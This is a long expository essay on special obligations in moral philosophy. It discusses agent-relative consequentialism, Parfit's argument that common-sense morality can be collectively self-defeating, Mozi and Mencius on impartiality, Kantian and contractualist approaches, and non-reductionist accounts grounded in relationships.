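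Some obligations hold even when violating one would prevent more violations of the same kind. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, although one broken promise is better than two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a general method for handling such cases. An outcome includes the act that leads to it, so Abe can rank an outcome in which he breaks a promise below one in which two other people break theirs.

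The method works for almost any moral theory. It gives an outcome a score of 1 if the theory permits the act that leads to it, and 0 if not. An act's outcome then has the highest available score exactly when the theory permits the act. The method fails when a theory permits none of the options. Some people might think that a father who can rescue only one of his two drowning children wrongs a child whichever he rescues. Both outcomes would then score 0, and since that would be the highest available score, the method would count both acts as permissible.

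Portmore also allows for prerogatives. If it is better from a woman's own position, all things considered, to keep her savings, but morally better to give them to strangers, she is permitted to do either.

### Whether the ranking explains anything

The method can produce a ranking to match any duty, which raises the suspicion that it only gives the duty a new name. Someone who asks why Ruth should look after her father learns little from being told that outcomes in which she does so rank higher for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the method to the Ten Commandments, and shows that a similar trick can turn utilitarianism into a form of Kantian ethics.

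Regan imagines that Jones's son Tommy has broken his leg. Jones thinks it is terrible, and Smith thinks it is a shame but not as bad as Jones thinks. People on different sides of Everest can disagree about its beauty and both be right, because different patterns of light reach them, but nothing comparable explains how Jones and Smith can both be right about the leg. Even if they can, Jones still has to say why he should act on the ranking from his own position when Smith's is equally correct. He may answer that everyone should act on their own ranking. But then that rule explains much of his duty, and the goodness of the outcome explains less of it than consequentialists usually want.

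Regan adds that the theory misdescribes how parents think. Most parents would agree that a benefit to the neighbour's child is just as good as the same benefit to their own, and would still favour their own. The theory also leads to bad advice. If Jones asks Smith which of their sons to help, Smith gets the result he ranks highest by saying "mine", although he knows that Jones ought to help his own son, Tommy.

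A better version of the theory ranks outcomes by what each person ought to prefer, without mentioning goodness. According to *Commonsense Consequentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Portmore tried to do without "good relative to me" after Mark Schroeder questioned whether the idea was coherent. A father can surely have reason to prefer his daughter's safety to another child's without thinking her safety is better for the world.

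What people should prefer can also differ from what anyone ought to do, so the ranking need not merely restate a duty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people. A mother whose child is in the smaller group should hope that he saves it, but she can still accept that he ought to save the larger one.

This is a good reply for families, but it doesn't explain why the father should prefer his daughter's safety. The natural answer is that she is his daughter. Agent-relative consequentialists can accept this and say that the relationship gives him a reason for the preference, which in turn gives him a reason to act. The obligation would then depend on the relationship, with the ranking as an intermediate step. This makes the theory consequentialist in form while leaving the relationship as basic as Broad thought it was.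 In *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Thomas (1997) makes a related proposal to move Sen's idea from the theory of value to the theory of practical reasoning.

The reply fits professional roles less well. A surgeon has no obvious reason to prefer that her new patient recover rather than a man across town with the same illness, but she must still treat her own patient. A defender could say that she should prefer outcomes in which she does her job, but that preference seems to come from her duty, so it can hardly explain the duty.

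### Two parents who cannot talk

Any moral theory that gives different people different aims also faces a practical problem. Parfit set it out in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) and developed it in *Reasons and Persons*. His main target was ordinary morality.

Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, they will cause each person's aims under the theory to be worse achieved than if none of them had done so. A person successfully follows a theory by doing whichever available act best achieves his or her own aims under it. Every member's aims must be worse achieved, so a lower total for the group is not enough.

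Suppose Nadia and Owen each have one child. Each parent can give their own child a benefit of 5 or the other's child a benefit of 10. They cannot communicate, and neither's choice affects the other's.

| | Owen favours his own child | Owen helps Nadia's child |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia favours her own child** | Nadia's child 5, Owen's child 5 | Nadia's child 15, Owen's child 0 |
| **Nadia helps Owen's child** | Nadia's child 0, Owen's child 15 | Nadia's child 10, Owen's child 10 |

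If Owen favours his own child, Nadia's child gets 5 units if she favours it and nothing if she doesn't. If Owen helps Nadia's child instead, it gets 15 if she favours it and 10 if she doesn't. So whatever Owen does, Nadia's child is 5 units better off if she favours it. The same is true for Owen and his child. But if both parents favour their own child, each child gets 5, when each could have had 10 if both had helped the other's child.

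By the formula for *V*ᵢ, Nadia should favour her own child only if 5*w* > 10, that is, if *w* > 2. Parents who gave their own children 1.5 times the weight of other children would help each other's children and avoid the problem. But a weight of 1.5 causes the same problem when the other child would gain 6 instead of 10, and any weight above 1 causes it in some possible case.

A shared aim cannot be self-defeating in this way. If Nadia and Owen both wanted the two children to do as well as possible overall, each would help the other's child. When people together produce the best outcome by a shared standard, none of them could have done better by acting differently, so their aim never requires them to abandon that outcome. They can still get stuck in a worse pattern that nobody can improve alone, so a shared aim does not guarantee the best result.

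Parents can usually talk, and most will meet again, so true two-person cases are rare, but Parfit thought cases with many people were common. Fishermen who each catch all they can for their own children may leave too few fish for anyone's children. Two lawyers who each do their best for their own client may get both clients longer sentences. Governments that each put their own citizens first may leave all their citizens worse off.

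### What Parfit would change

Parfit proposed that when common-sense morality is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what will better achieve each person's aims. On this view, Nadia and Owen should each help the other's child.

He added a principle for situations where some people will not cooperate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a village has 100 fishermen with one child each. If a fisherman limits his catch, his own child loses 5 units of food, but the extra fish left to breed provide a quarter of a unit for every child in the village.

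| Fishermen who hold back | Change for the child of each one who holds back |
|---|---|
| 1 | −4.75 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 21 | +0.25 |
| 100 | +20 |

The threshold is 21, the smallest number at which the children of those who hold back do better than if nobody held back. On Parfit's proposal, a fisherman ought to hold back if he believes at least 21 people, counting himself, will do so. If he expects fewer, the new principle does not apply, and he may go on fishing for his own child. With only two parents, the threshold is two, so Nadia must help Owen's child if she believes Owen will help hers, but not otherwise.

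A fisherman moved only by love for his child would fish freely, even when enough others held back. His child would get 4.75 units more than if he held back too, and the children whose fathers held back would get less. The principle therefore requires him to hold back, though his aim of feeding his own child does not.

Parfit argued that common-sense morality already points towards this revision. If parents could communicate, each could do best for his own child by promising to cooperate if all the others promised too. Common-sense morality would require him to make that promise and keep it. Parfit thought it odd that it should require the opposite just because the parents could not talk.

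Parfit did not expect people to follow the revised principles in every case. Suppose two parents each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live instead of the six who would live if each saved the other's. Parfit accepted that a loving parent may be unable to leave her own child to die, and that children must bear the consequences if their parents are to love them. He thought governments had much less excuse for not following the principles.

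The revision moves common-sense morality towards act consequentialism only when the people to whom each of us has special obligations would all gain. Parfit also considered a wholly agent-neutral version, in which each of us would help everyone to achieve their special aims, but he did not argue for it. Some people would lose from that change, so we could not tell them that their present morality fails by its own standards.

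Suppose instead that Owen is richer and can give his own child 12 or Nadia's child 15, while Nadia can still give her own child 5 or his child 10. If both favour their own, Nadia's child gets 5 and Owen's gets 12. If both help the other's, Nadia's child gets 15 and Owen's gets 10. An impartial observer would want them to help each other's children, but Owen's child would lose 2 units, so common-sense morality does not defeat itself here. Adams (1989) argues in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* that the deepest disagreements between personal loyalty and impartial benevolence are of this kind, and that Parfit's argument does not apply to them.

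Adams also reports Arthur Kuflik's reply that common-sense morality needs no revision, because it already requires the fishermen to try to organise a limit and condemns a man who lets his children benefit unfairly from other people's restraint. Parfit granted this. Gruzalski (1986), in *Parfit's unified theory of morality*, likewise concludes that the revision brings common-sense morality no closer to consequentialism. He adds that the charge of self-defeat does not apply where our duties concern rights, following rules, or goods that people have only by comparison with others. For example, a lawyer who wants her client to win a lawsuit has no reason to think that both sides could do better at winning.

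### Acting for a child and bringing about a result

Adams suspects that Parfit assumed a consequentialist picture of duty from the start. Parfit described Nadia's aim as a state of affairs, such as "that my child does well" or "that I benefit my child". Owen could help bring about either. But many people who reject consequentialism think that her duty is simply to benefit her child, and Owen cannot act on that aim for her.

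In Adams's example, a doctor can either do her best for the patient in front of her or neglect him to earn money for equipment that would help her do better for many later patients. If she aims to treat her patients as well as possible over her career, she may have reason to neglect him, but if she aims to do her best for her current patient, she treats him now. Many people would say she should treat him now if enough is at stake for him, and they already know that acting on principle can lead to worse results. Pointing this out to them therefore doesn't show that their theory fails in its own terms.

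This reply is convincing about the doctor, but less so about Nadia. Parfit allowed that parents may want to give some things to their children personally, and described a case in which each parent can help the other to do so. But a father who insisted on rescuing his child himself, when somebody else had a better chance of succeeding, would be badly confused about what he owed. Parents have a duty to act for their children largely because it matters how the children fare. If Nadia favours her child and the child gets 5 instead of 10, she has done her duty, but she has good reason to regret that both she and Owen did theirs.

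Adams's other main objection is to the claim that morality must succeed when everyone follows it perfectly. He doubts that this matters, since people never will. He thinks it more important to ask what would happen if a society taught a morality and people followed it as imperfectly as they usually do, which the table does not show. Preston-Roedder (2014), in *A Better World*, sides with Parfit, because he thinks morality is largely a system for regulating behaviour in general. A principle seems open to serious objection if all the village's children would starve when everyone obeyed it and a better principle is available, but the objection is weaker if hardly anybody would obey the better one.

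Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, questions whether cooperation is valuable in itself. He borrows a case from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a human wants to save lives and an alien wants only to save paperclips. Whatever the alien does, the human saves a billion more lives and two fewer paperclips by refusing to cooperate. Mutual cooperation would save more lives and more paperclips than mutual refusal, but when the choices are independent, it seems terrible for the human to cooperate. The case suggests that Nadia should still help Owen's child, but because the child's welfare matters rather than because cooperation is valuable in itself. An impartialist can give that reason without a special principle about cooperation.

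### Building cooperation into the ranking

Agent-relative consequentialists cannot simply adopt Parfit's revision, because their theory contains only one requirement, to bring about the best outcome by one's own ranking. Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau raised this kind of self-defeat problem against them in 2019. In their example, Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children if they are not treated with a drug. Each has one dose, which would prevent one of their own killings if they took it, or two of the other person's if they gave it away. If each must minimise their own killings, both treat themselves and each kills two children, whereas each would have killed only one if they had treated each other.

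Forcehimes and Semrau concluded that agent-relative consequentialism violates the highly plausible principle that a moral theory should never give everyone more reason to prefer the world where they all act wrongly to the one where they all act rightly.

Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, replies that this is Parfit's problem in different words, or close enough for Parfit's solution to work. He builds the solution into how each person ranks outcomes. In such cases, each person must rank the outcome in which everyone cooperates above every outcome in which they do not. If only some will cooperate, each must prefer to be among them, provided there are enough. He defends the change as a modest repair to an otherwise plausible theory. He also argues, following Parfit, that it corrects the common mistake of looking only at the effects of single acts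 and ignoring what people do together.

The repair gives the right instructions, but it requires Nadia to rank the outcome in which both children get 10 above the one in which hers gets 15 and Owen's gets nothing. On the original formula, any parent who faces the dilemma has the opposite preference, because 15*w* is greater than 10*w* + 10 whenever *w* is more than 2. Nadia might well prefer the equal outcome because she thinks it unfair to take Owen's help and give none. But then her belief about fairness determines her ranking, which makes it harder to answer the old complaint that the ranking only restates her duties.

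### When a theory's truth would make things worse

Preston-Roedder uses a related kind of self-defeat against impartial theories, asking what would be lost if such a theory were true, whether or not anybody believed it, rather than what would happen if everyone followed it, as Parfit did.

Preston-Roedder calls people morally autonomous when they can choose among different lives without acting wrongly. If act consequentialism were true, a woman who married the man she loved would act wrongly whenever another choice would do more good, so she would have very little moral autonomy. Act consequentialism gives everyone the aim of bringing about the best possible outcome. If moral autonomy is good for people, then the theory's truth would make the world worse by its own standard, at least in this respect, and Preston-Roedder takes this as some reason to reject it.

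Arguing from what would be good to what is true is usually a mistake; nobody should believe in an afterlife because it would be nice to have one. Preston-Roedder thinks that morality may be different, because achieving good things is part of its point. He claims only that the argument makes sense and that its conclusion holds other things being equal. The argument also supports prerogatives much better than special obligations, which leave people with less moral autonomy. A defender of special obligations would have to argue that children are better off just by having a claim on somebody, even before anyone acts on it.

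### The traveller's family

The Chinese philosopher Mozi made a much older case for impartiality in the fifth century BC. He imagined a man going into a battle from which he may not return, and an official leaving on a long and dangerous mission. Each must leave his parents, wife and children in a friend's care. One friend is impartial and looks after other people's families as he would his own. The other is partial and says he could not care for a friend's parents as he does for his own, so he leaves his friend hungry and cold. Mozi thought nobody would be foolish enough to choose the partial friend. He argued that even people who speak against impartiality would choose the impartial one, which contradicts what they say.

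Mozi's traveller resembles Nadia, whose child does best if Owen puts that child first. The traveller is not inconsistent, because his reason for wanting an impartial carer is wholly partial. To show that the traveller should be impartial himself, Mozi would need something like Parfit's claim that a morality must work when everyone follows it.

Mozi also gave the traveller only two friends to choose between. A third might take friendship very seriously and feed the traveller's family because he had given his word. He could be a safer choice than a strict impartialist, who might give the family's rice to hungrier people. Mozi would probably have denied that impartial people would do this, since he expected impartial care to make fathers kinder and sons more devoted.

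Another of Mozi's arguments comes closer to the two-parent table. A devoted son wants other people to treat his parents well, and he achieves this by treating their parents well first, so that they do the same in return. This is good advice where people repay kindness, as they often do in a village. It does not help Nadia, because nothing she does will affect Owen's choice.

Mencius, a follower of Confucius who lived in the fourth century BC, said that Mozi's doctrine amounted to having no father. He also answered Yi Zhi, a follower of Mozi who held that people should care for everyone without distinction but begin with their parents. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really believed that a man loves his neighbour's baby as much as his brother's. He said that Heaven gives living things a single root, and that Yi Zhi had given them two. He did not discuss the traveller.

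Readers often take the single root to be family affection. Mencius did think that concern for other people grows out of it. He advised a king to treat the elders of his own family as they deserved, and then to treat the elders of other families the same way. This is partly a claim about how people come to care for anyone, so it doesn't prove that they owe more to their relatives. But if it is true, it suggests an answer to Mozi. The traveller should look for a friend who is devoted to his own parents, because he will have learned from that devotion to look after someone else's.

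## Deriving special obligations from principles that everyone could accept

Mozi's traveller wants to know only which carer would be best for his own family, whereas Immanuel Kant and the philosophers he influenced ask whether a principle could hold for everybody, including the people who lose by it. To defend parents who favour their own children, these philosophers have to show that the parents can justify doing so to each person who goes without. They need not show that favouring them increases total well-being, because they do not add up benefits.

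### Kant's room for choice

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant said that everyone has a duty to adopt two aims: their own perfection and the happiness of others. The second gives rise to a duty of beneficence. Unlike a duty to repay a debt, which specifies what must be paid and to whom, beneficence only requires people to make it their policy to help others. Kant wrote that the moral law "cannot definitely assign how and how much" they should do, and he called this room for choice latitude.

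Kant also left people free to favour those they love. Marcia Baron and Melissa Seymour Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, quote him as writing that he could vary his help "greatly in accordance with the different objects of my love" and still follow a universal policy. They find no evidence for the common belief that Kant wanted people to choose impartially among everyone they could help. But they think it would be wrong to help nobody outside one's own circle.

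Scholars disagree about which reasons justify not helping. Kant said that latitude only lets one duty limit another, as love of one's parents may limit love of one's neighbour, and does not permit exceptions to the policy of helping others. On a strict reading, a woman may ignore a charity's appeal because she is looking after her father, but not because she would rather watch television. *Balancing commitments* (Wilson, 2017) describes Thomas Hill's more relaxed reading, on which people may sometimes pass up a chance to help simply because they would prefer to do something else.

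On either reading, latitude permits parents to favor their own children but does not require them to. Suppose a father spends every Saturday coaching other people's children and never spends one with his daughter. He has made the happiness of others his aim and has chosen whom to help. If beneficence were his only duty to her, she would have no more claim on his Saturdays than the children he coaches. Galvin raises a similar problem in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*. Kant's argument may rule out a policy of never helping anyone, but does not identify the people we have a duty to help.

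Baron and Fahmy answer that people have stricter duties to their children and friends in addition to general beneficence. Kant agreed, holding that children have a right to their parents' care because their parents brought them into the world without the children's consent. Prusak later revived this argument. On this argument, however, the obligation comes from having created the child, and the latitude in the duty of beneficence does not explain it.

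### Making love more than tolerable

Kantians have put more effort into answering Stocker's example of a hospital patient who is hurt to learn that his friend visited out of duty. Baron argued that a sense of duty can stay in the background, so the friend may visit out of affection as long as he would not visit if it were wrong.

Barbara Herman at first gave a similar answer, but later decided that "toleration is not enough", as Donald Wilson recounts in *Moral Deliberation and Desire Development* (2009). She thought attachment should have value in a moral theory and not merely be allowed. She also rejected the argument that people need close relationships to stay sane enough to act morally, because that would make a friend valuable for his effect on one's mental health.

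Herman suggested that a person's concerns shape one another as they develop. For example, a man who loves his wife and wants a better job wants one that fits his marriage, so he never seriously considers one with constant travel. Respect for other people can shape love in the same way. A mother who has grown up with that respect doesn't have to restrain a wish to help her son by bribing his examiner, because the idea never occurs to her.

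This is a convincing picture of a decent parent, but it leaves open how much she should do for her son when a stranger is starving. In *Moral Literacy* (2007), Herman wrote that we may even have to meet "higher-function needs close to us" before more basic needs far away. She argued that helping distant strangers is usually the responsibility of their own governments, so when it passes to us it must fit around our duties at home. Wilson replies that she has not shown why the distant needs must fit around the nearby ones and not the reverse. He argues that if a friend breaks a promise to support someone and the task falls to me, it need not come after all my existing commitments. Its priority depends on what is at stake for each person, which requires the weighing that Herman hoped to avoid.

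In *Thinking About Imperfect Duties*, Herman (2014) herself called the appeal to latitude "more the form than the substance of a solution". She proposed that duties leave room for discretion because the people we help need us to use it, rather than to give us time off from helping. On this view, a father may choose between swimming and violin lessons because somebody has to judge what suits his daughter. This explains why parents need discretion, but it assumes that they are already responsible for their children.

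### Barry's two levels and Nagel's two standpoints

Brian Barry defended second-order impartiality in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). He thought critics of impartiality were mostly attacking something its defenders did not believe. The critics pictured a father treating his daughter as one child among millions, while the defenders wanted rules that everybody could accept. Baron, in *Impartiality and Friendship*, had also argued that many of the criticisms confuse impartiality in individual conduct with impartiality in choosing rules, though she thought some real disagreements remained.

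Barry started from the fact that people who disagree about how to live still need common rules. A devout grandmother and a single man who lives for his friends can both accept rules that let each of them decide how to spend their time, money and affection. Neither could live as they wish under a rule that required equal concern for everyone in every choice.

However, equal freedom to favour one's family is worth little to someone who has no family, so we also need to know how the rules affect the people they help least.

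In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), Thomas Nagel described the conflict as one between two standpoints within each person. From her personal standpoint, a mother cares about her own life and above all about her daughter. From the impersonal standpoint, she sees that her daughter is one of many children, who all matter equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Nagel asking whether the impersonal standpoint should dominate our practical reasoning, or whether "the fact that we each have our own life to live" is just as fundamental.

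Nagel did not think people could give up either standpoint. When the mother looks at the world impersonally, she sees that every other parent has a personal standpoint like hers. She can therefore want room for her own attachments without claiming a special privilege, since she recognises that others need the same room. Nagel concluded that principles are acceptable only if nobody who takes both standpoints into account could reasonably reject them.

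### Comparing complaints

T. M. Scanlon made reasonable rejection the test of right and wrong. The people in his imagined agreement know who they are, unlike the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but they all want principles that the others can accept too. Someone can reasonably reject a principle if his complaint against it is stronger than any individual's complaint against some alternative. We compare complaints one person at a time, so a thousand people's slight complaints do not together outweigh one person's serious complaint.

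We can use the test to compare two principles for parents. *Priority* requires them to put their own children's interests first. *Equal concern* requires them to give every child's interests the same weight in every choice.

| | Strongest complaint against priority | Strongest complaint against equal concern |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Her parents may be poor or incompetent, and other parents will put their own children first | Her parents must leave her whenever another child would gain slightly more |
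| Parent | She must give up some plans of her own and pass over strangers who would gain more | She can never commit herself to her child, because any choice may have to favour another |
| Needy stranger | He may die for lack of money that someone else's child spends on riding lessons | Nobody in particular has to help him, and he competes with everyone else in need |

The stranger's complaint against priority is the strongest in the table when his life is at stake, so he can reasonably reject priority without limits. Suppose instead that parents must put their children first when the needs are similar, but must help people in desperate need if they can do so without depriving their children of anything very important. The stranger can still complain that he misses out on smaller benefits. This is less serious than the child's complaint against equal concern, because a small child needs somebody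 who will look after her for years and not only until a better use for the time comes up. Strict equal concern can therefore be reasonably rejected, but limited priority cannot.

The argument so far might establish only a prerogative, so we also have to compare limited priority with a principle that merely permits parents to put their children first. Parents have some reason to prefer the permission, because it leaves them freer. But a child whose parents decide not to put her first cannot find new parents, so her complaint is stronger than theirs. The test therefore supports an obligation, which Kant's latitude could not. It gives weaker support to obligations between adult friends, because they can usually look after themselves.

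Comparing complaints one at a time causes trouble when many lives are at stake. In Chappell and Meissner's example, a parent can save either her own child or five strangers. Scanlon allowed numbers to break a tie between equally strong complaints. If the child's complaint is no stronger than a stranger's, the parent must save the five. If it is stronger because this is her parent, there is no tie to break, and even a billion strangers would not outweigh it. Most people think the number needed to outweigh the child lies somewhere between five and a billion. A contractualist can reach that answer only by letting numbers count in some other way, which makes the theory more like the ones it was meant to replace.

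### A patient and a compatriot

One principle would have doctors put their own patients first, within fair public limits. Another would have them always treat whoever would benefit most. Under the second principle, a woman halfway through her treatment could lose her doctor to someone slightly sicker. Her complaint against that principle is stronger than the complaint a patient across town could make against the first, if he has a doctor of his own. But if he has no doctor and is dying, his complaint is stronger than that of a woman waiting for a routine check-up, so her doctor should go to him.

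The test also helps with secret medical experiments, which seemed to violate something basic that doctors owe each patient. A patient whose doctor deceives him has a strong complaint against a principle that allows such experiments. Future patients need the knowledge, but researchers can usually get it from volunteers, so future patients have only a weak complaint against a principle that requires consent.

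Priority for compatriots is harder to justify in this way. Suppose the teacher in Gothenburg can pay either for a poorer Swede's new furniture or for a destitute Rwandan's medicine. The Rwandan can reasonably reject a principle that puts the furniture first. The Swede cannot object, as the child could, that she would have nobody to look after her, because the Swedish state still does. The Swede can reasonably insist that the teacher help maintain the institutions they share, and perhaps that Swedes come first when the needs are similar.

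This result depends on allowing the Rwandan to object. If only Swedes could reject principles, almost any degree of priority for Swedes might pass. The people behind Rawls's veil choose principles for a single society, though Rawls added a second agreement between representatives of different societies. Amartya Sen calls impartiality "closed" when it considers only the members of a fixed group, and "open" when it also takes account of outsiders' views.

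### Whose money it is

In the comparison for parents, we took what each family owned as given, although Macleod attributed most of the conflict between parents' devotion and justice to unfair shares. Suppose one family has £90,000 and another £10,000, and a decent upbringing costs £30,000. If both families put their own child first, one child has three times what she needs and the other has a third of what she needs. If each family had £50,000, both children would have enough, and neither would have much reason to object to parents putting their own child first. We therefore cannot test a principle for parents without also testing the rules on property and tax.

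Kant noticed a similar problem. He thought that rich people were able to help others mostly because of unjust governments, and he doubted whether their help deserved to "be called beneficence at all". If their help is really repayment, they too lose the latitude to choose whom to help. A man who owes money to a stranger may not give it to his daughter instead just because he loves her more.

Herman treats public and private duties as parts of one system, in which institutions have failed if they leave too much welfare provision to individuals. This correctly identifies what needs reform, but it leaves open what a rich mother should do with her money before the reform comes. Nagel was more pessimistic. He thought that when the gap between rich and poor is extreme, there may be no principle that everyone must accept, because the rich could reasonably refuse to give up most of what they have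 and the poor could reasonably reject any principle that requires less of the rich. If so, the test gives no answer in many of the cases where a family's claims conflict most sharply with a stranger's.

### What the neglected child can say

Contractualists can explain why a neglected child has a complaint of her own. A principle permitting the neglect fails because of what it would do to children like her, so her father cannot justify the neglect to her. Under Hooker's rule consequentialism, the justification for the rule against neglect depends on the total good the rule does, and her complaint is only a small part of that total.

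The daughter whose aunt brought her up is a harder case. She never lacked anything, so she has little reason to reject a principle that lets fathers hand their children over to devoted aunts. She may reply that it matters to a child whether her own father cares about her. But this reply assumes that fatherhood is important in itself, and the test was supposed to explain why a father owes his daughter anything special.

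The same difficulty affects the mother's complaint against equal concern. If she objects that the principle would make her betray her daughter, she assumes that she already owes her daughter something. She could object instead that her life would be lonelier without close relationships. That objection assumes no obligation, but its strength depends on how much she would lose, and some parents would lose very little.

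A contractualist could also say that people have reasons to care for those they love before they have any duty to, and that the test turns some of these reasons into duties. This avoids the circularity and fits how most parents think. But it makes the relationship itself a source of reasons, so the universal principle explains only why some of them become obligations.

### Morality as a relationship

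Some philosophers understand general duties as arising from a relationship between all persons, rather than deriving special obligations from general duties. R. Jay Wallace argued in *The Moral Nexus* (2019) that moral requirements connect people in pairs, so that one person's duty corresponds to another's claim. Scanlon held that people who treat each other in ways they can justify stand in a relation of "mutual recognition", which is much less personal than friendship but worth having for its own sake.

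Scheffler doubted that mutual recognition is a relationship in the sense that matters. Friends know each other and have a history, whereas most people will never meet. It also seems to be an ideal that people might achieve by behaving well. A man who hopes to become friends with a woman he met at a party may have a reason to visit her in hospital, but she can't yet blame him for staying away.

In response, Vandieken (2022), in *Moral friends?*, distinguishes a relationship from the standards for conducting it well. A father who feels nothing for his son is still his father, but a bad one, because he falls short of those standards. Similarly, people can be in a moral relationship even if they treat one another badly. A relationship also does not require a shared history. Scientists in different countries working on the same vaccine may owe one another information before they have met, whereas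 two commuters who nod to each other every morning may have no real relationship.

Wallace himself had raised another doubt in 2011. Nationality and family shape people's sense of who they are, but hardly anyone feels tied to a stranger merely because both are rational. Vandieken answers that people can be deeply hurt when others do not recognise them as having claims. He describes an asylum seeker in Germany who needs leg surgery. A health officer refuses it, explaining that the man is not allowed to work anyway. The explanation wrongs the man further, and repeated treatment of this kind could destroy his self-respect.

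The example shows that strangers' attitudes matter a great deal, but the insult may depend on a duty that already existed. The officer humiliates the man by treating a valid claim as if it were nothing, so the claim seems to come before the insult. Vandieken replies that duties alone cannot explain such vulnerability. Citizens of two countries may have the same right to free speech, but each is vulnerable mainly to whether their own compatriots respect it. This is true of rights that people hold against their compatriots, but it is less clear that it extends to the asylum seeker, who was vulnerable to the officer mainly because the officer controlled his treatment.

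If Vandieken is right, a woman who helps her friend and a woman who helps a stranger after a robbery have reasons of the same general kind. One can say "he is my friend" and the other "she is my moral fellow". This makes special obligations look less like exceptions to morality. But Vandieken accepts that the two relationships can conflict, and the account does not settle which should come first. It also fits parents awkwardly, because Vandieken's moral relationship holds between rational agents who can understand and respond to reasons, and a newborn baby cannot yet do either.

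## Grounding special obligations in the relationship or the person

The daughter whose aunt brought her up still asks why her father was not there, and none of the universal theories fully answers her question. Non-reductionists think philosophers have been looking for the wrong kind of answer. In their view, the fact that she is his daughter can explain what he owes her without appeal to any more general duty.

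According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionism has become the minority view. Non-reductionism appeals mainly because it fits how people think. A woman who collects her mother from the airport does it because it is her mother, and she would be surprised to learn that her real reason was the general usefulness of families. Lange quotes Simon Keller's remark that it would be depressing if, in such cases, "we are systematically misperceiving our reasons". This does not settle the debate, since a depressing conclusion can still be true. Reductionists reply, much as Godwin did, that the reasons that motivate people need not be the reasons that justify their actions. Lange thinks the debate has reached an impasse.

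A speaker can excuse himself from a conference talk by saying "My mother is in the hospital," and some philosophers take this as evidence that the relationship itself creates an obligation. Brogaard points out that the excuse fails if his mother is only visiting a friend there or having a tattoo removed, or if he adds that he hopes the poison in her coffee kills her. She thinks the excuse is shorthand for saying that a visit would be good for his mother and that her good matters to him. But he could not excuse himself by saying that somebody else's mother was ill and would like a visit. His mother's need and the fact that she is his mother both seem to matter, and non-reductionists disagree about how the two are related.

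### From valuing a friendship to owing something

In "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997), Scheffler argued that special obligations are built into the way people value one another's company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument roughly like this:

1. We have good reason to value some relationships for their own sake, and not only as a means to something else.
2. Part of valuing a relationship in this way is seeing it as a source of special obligations.
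3. So we have good reason to see ourselves as having special obligations.

The second premise is easiest to accept in cases of neglect. If a man says he treasures an old friend but sees no more reason to visit him in hospital than to visit any other patient, we would doubt his claim. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler describes valuing a relationship as partly a disposition to treat the other person's needs, interests and desires as giving one reasons one would not otherwise have. The argument does not require the relationship to be chosen, so it applies to sisters as well as friends. If it works, it also answers the voluntarist objection.

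However, Scheffler's argument concludes only that we have reason to see ourselves as having special obligations, and we may not have them. A patient may have good reason to believe that she will recover, because optimism will help her, but that reason is not evidence that she will recover. His argument would have the same weakness if our only reason for valuing friendship were that it makes us happier.

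He can say that friendship deserves to matter to us in this way, whether or not it makes us happier. For comparison, a walker who fears a bull sees it as dangerous, and if the bull warrants fear, then it is dangerous. Similarly, if friendship warrants the kind of valuing that includes a belief in obligations, then the obligations are real. This closes the gap, but it makes the first premise much harder to establish. Someone who doubts special obligations will say that friendship warrants affection, delight and a good deal of time, but not the belief that one is bound. The argument therefore cannot persuade Godwin, but it does show that his view implies that most people value their friends in a way that rests on a mistake.

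It is also unclear whether valuing a friendship means seeing obligations or only reasons. A woman can treat her friend's bad week as a reason to ring him without thinking that she would wrong him by not ringing. Scheffler's premise is more convincing when applied to the friendship as a whole. If she thought that no amount of neglect could wrong her friend, it would be odd to say that she valued the friendship properly.

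The reading group that enrolled Jeske without asking her also seems to be a problem for Scheffler's view. She has reason to value being a member, because she and the others would gain from it, so she apparently has reason to see herself as obligated to attend. Scheffler can fairly reply that those gains are reasons to value the group as a means, and that she does not yet have any relationship with its members that she could value for its own sake.

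### One lifebelt

Suppose that Hannah is alone on a pier with one lifebelt. Her friend Leo and a stranger have both fallen into the sea, and each will drown without it. Most people think she should throw it to Leo. Keller sorted the non-reductionist explanations by whether they appeal to Hannah's projects, the friendship or Leo himself.

The projects view comes from Bernard Williams, who thought that some commitments, which he called ground projects, give a person's life meaning and help make her who she is. Hannah's friendship with Leo may be one of these. But on this view, her reason for saving him is a fact about her own life, even though he is the one drowning. It is also hard to explain on this view why she must save him. As Lange notes, someone whose project is playing the drums is free to give it up. If Hannah had lately become absorbed in her career, the friendship would be less of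 a project for her, but it is hard to believe that this would weaken Leo's claim to the lifebelt.

*Accounting for the Normative Force of Project-Dependent Reasons*, a chapter published in 2025, disputes the assumption that people may ignore their projects. It argues against Scheffler, who held that ignoring the reasons a project provides is not wrong, partly on the ground that valuing a project already involves having reasons to keep responding to it. Even so, a novelist who abandons her novel does not wrong the novel, whereas Hannah would wrong Leo. Some defenders of the view answer that a friendship is a joint project. This is better, because a co-author can complain if the other walks out, but the complaint then seems to come from what the two share rather than from the project's place in either one's life.

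Michael Sandel made the bolder claim that family and political community partly constitute the self, so people cannot choose whether to accept the obligations that come with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of this claim. The first, that other people help to make us what we are, is true, but bullies do that too and we owe them nothing for it. The second, that an American could not have been the same person had she been born in France, is doubtful. On either reading, the claim would seem to imply that a woman born into a sexist society owes obedience to the men around her.

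On the relationships view, Hannah's obligation comes from the friendship. Scheffler appeals to the value of relationships, as does Niko Kolodny in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003). This explains why slaves owe their masters nothing, since that relationship has no value. Jeske thinks the friendship grounds the obligation directly, without appeal to its value, so she needs another way to exclude slavery.

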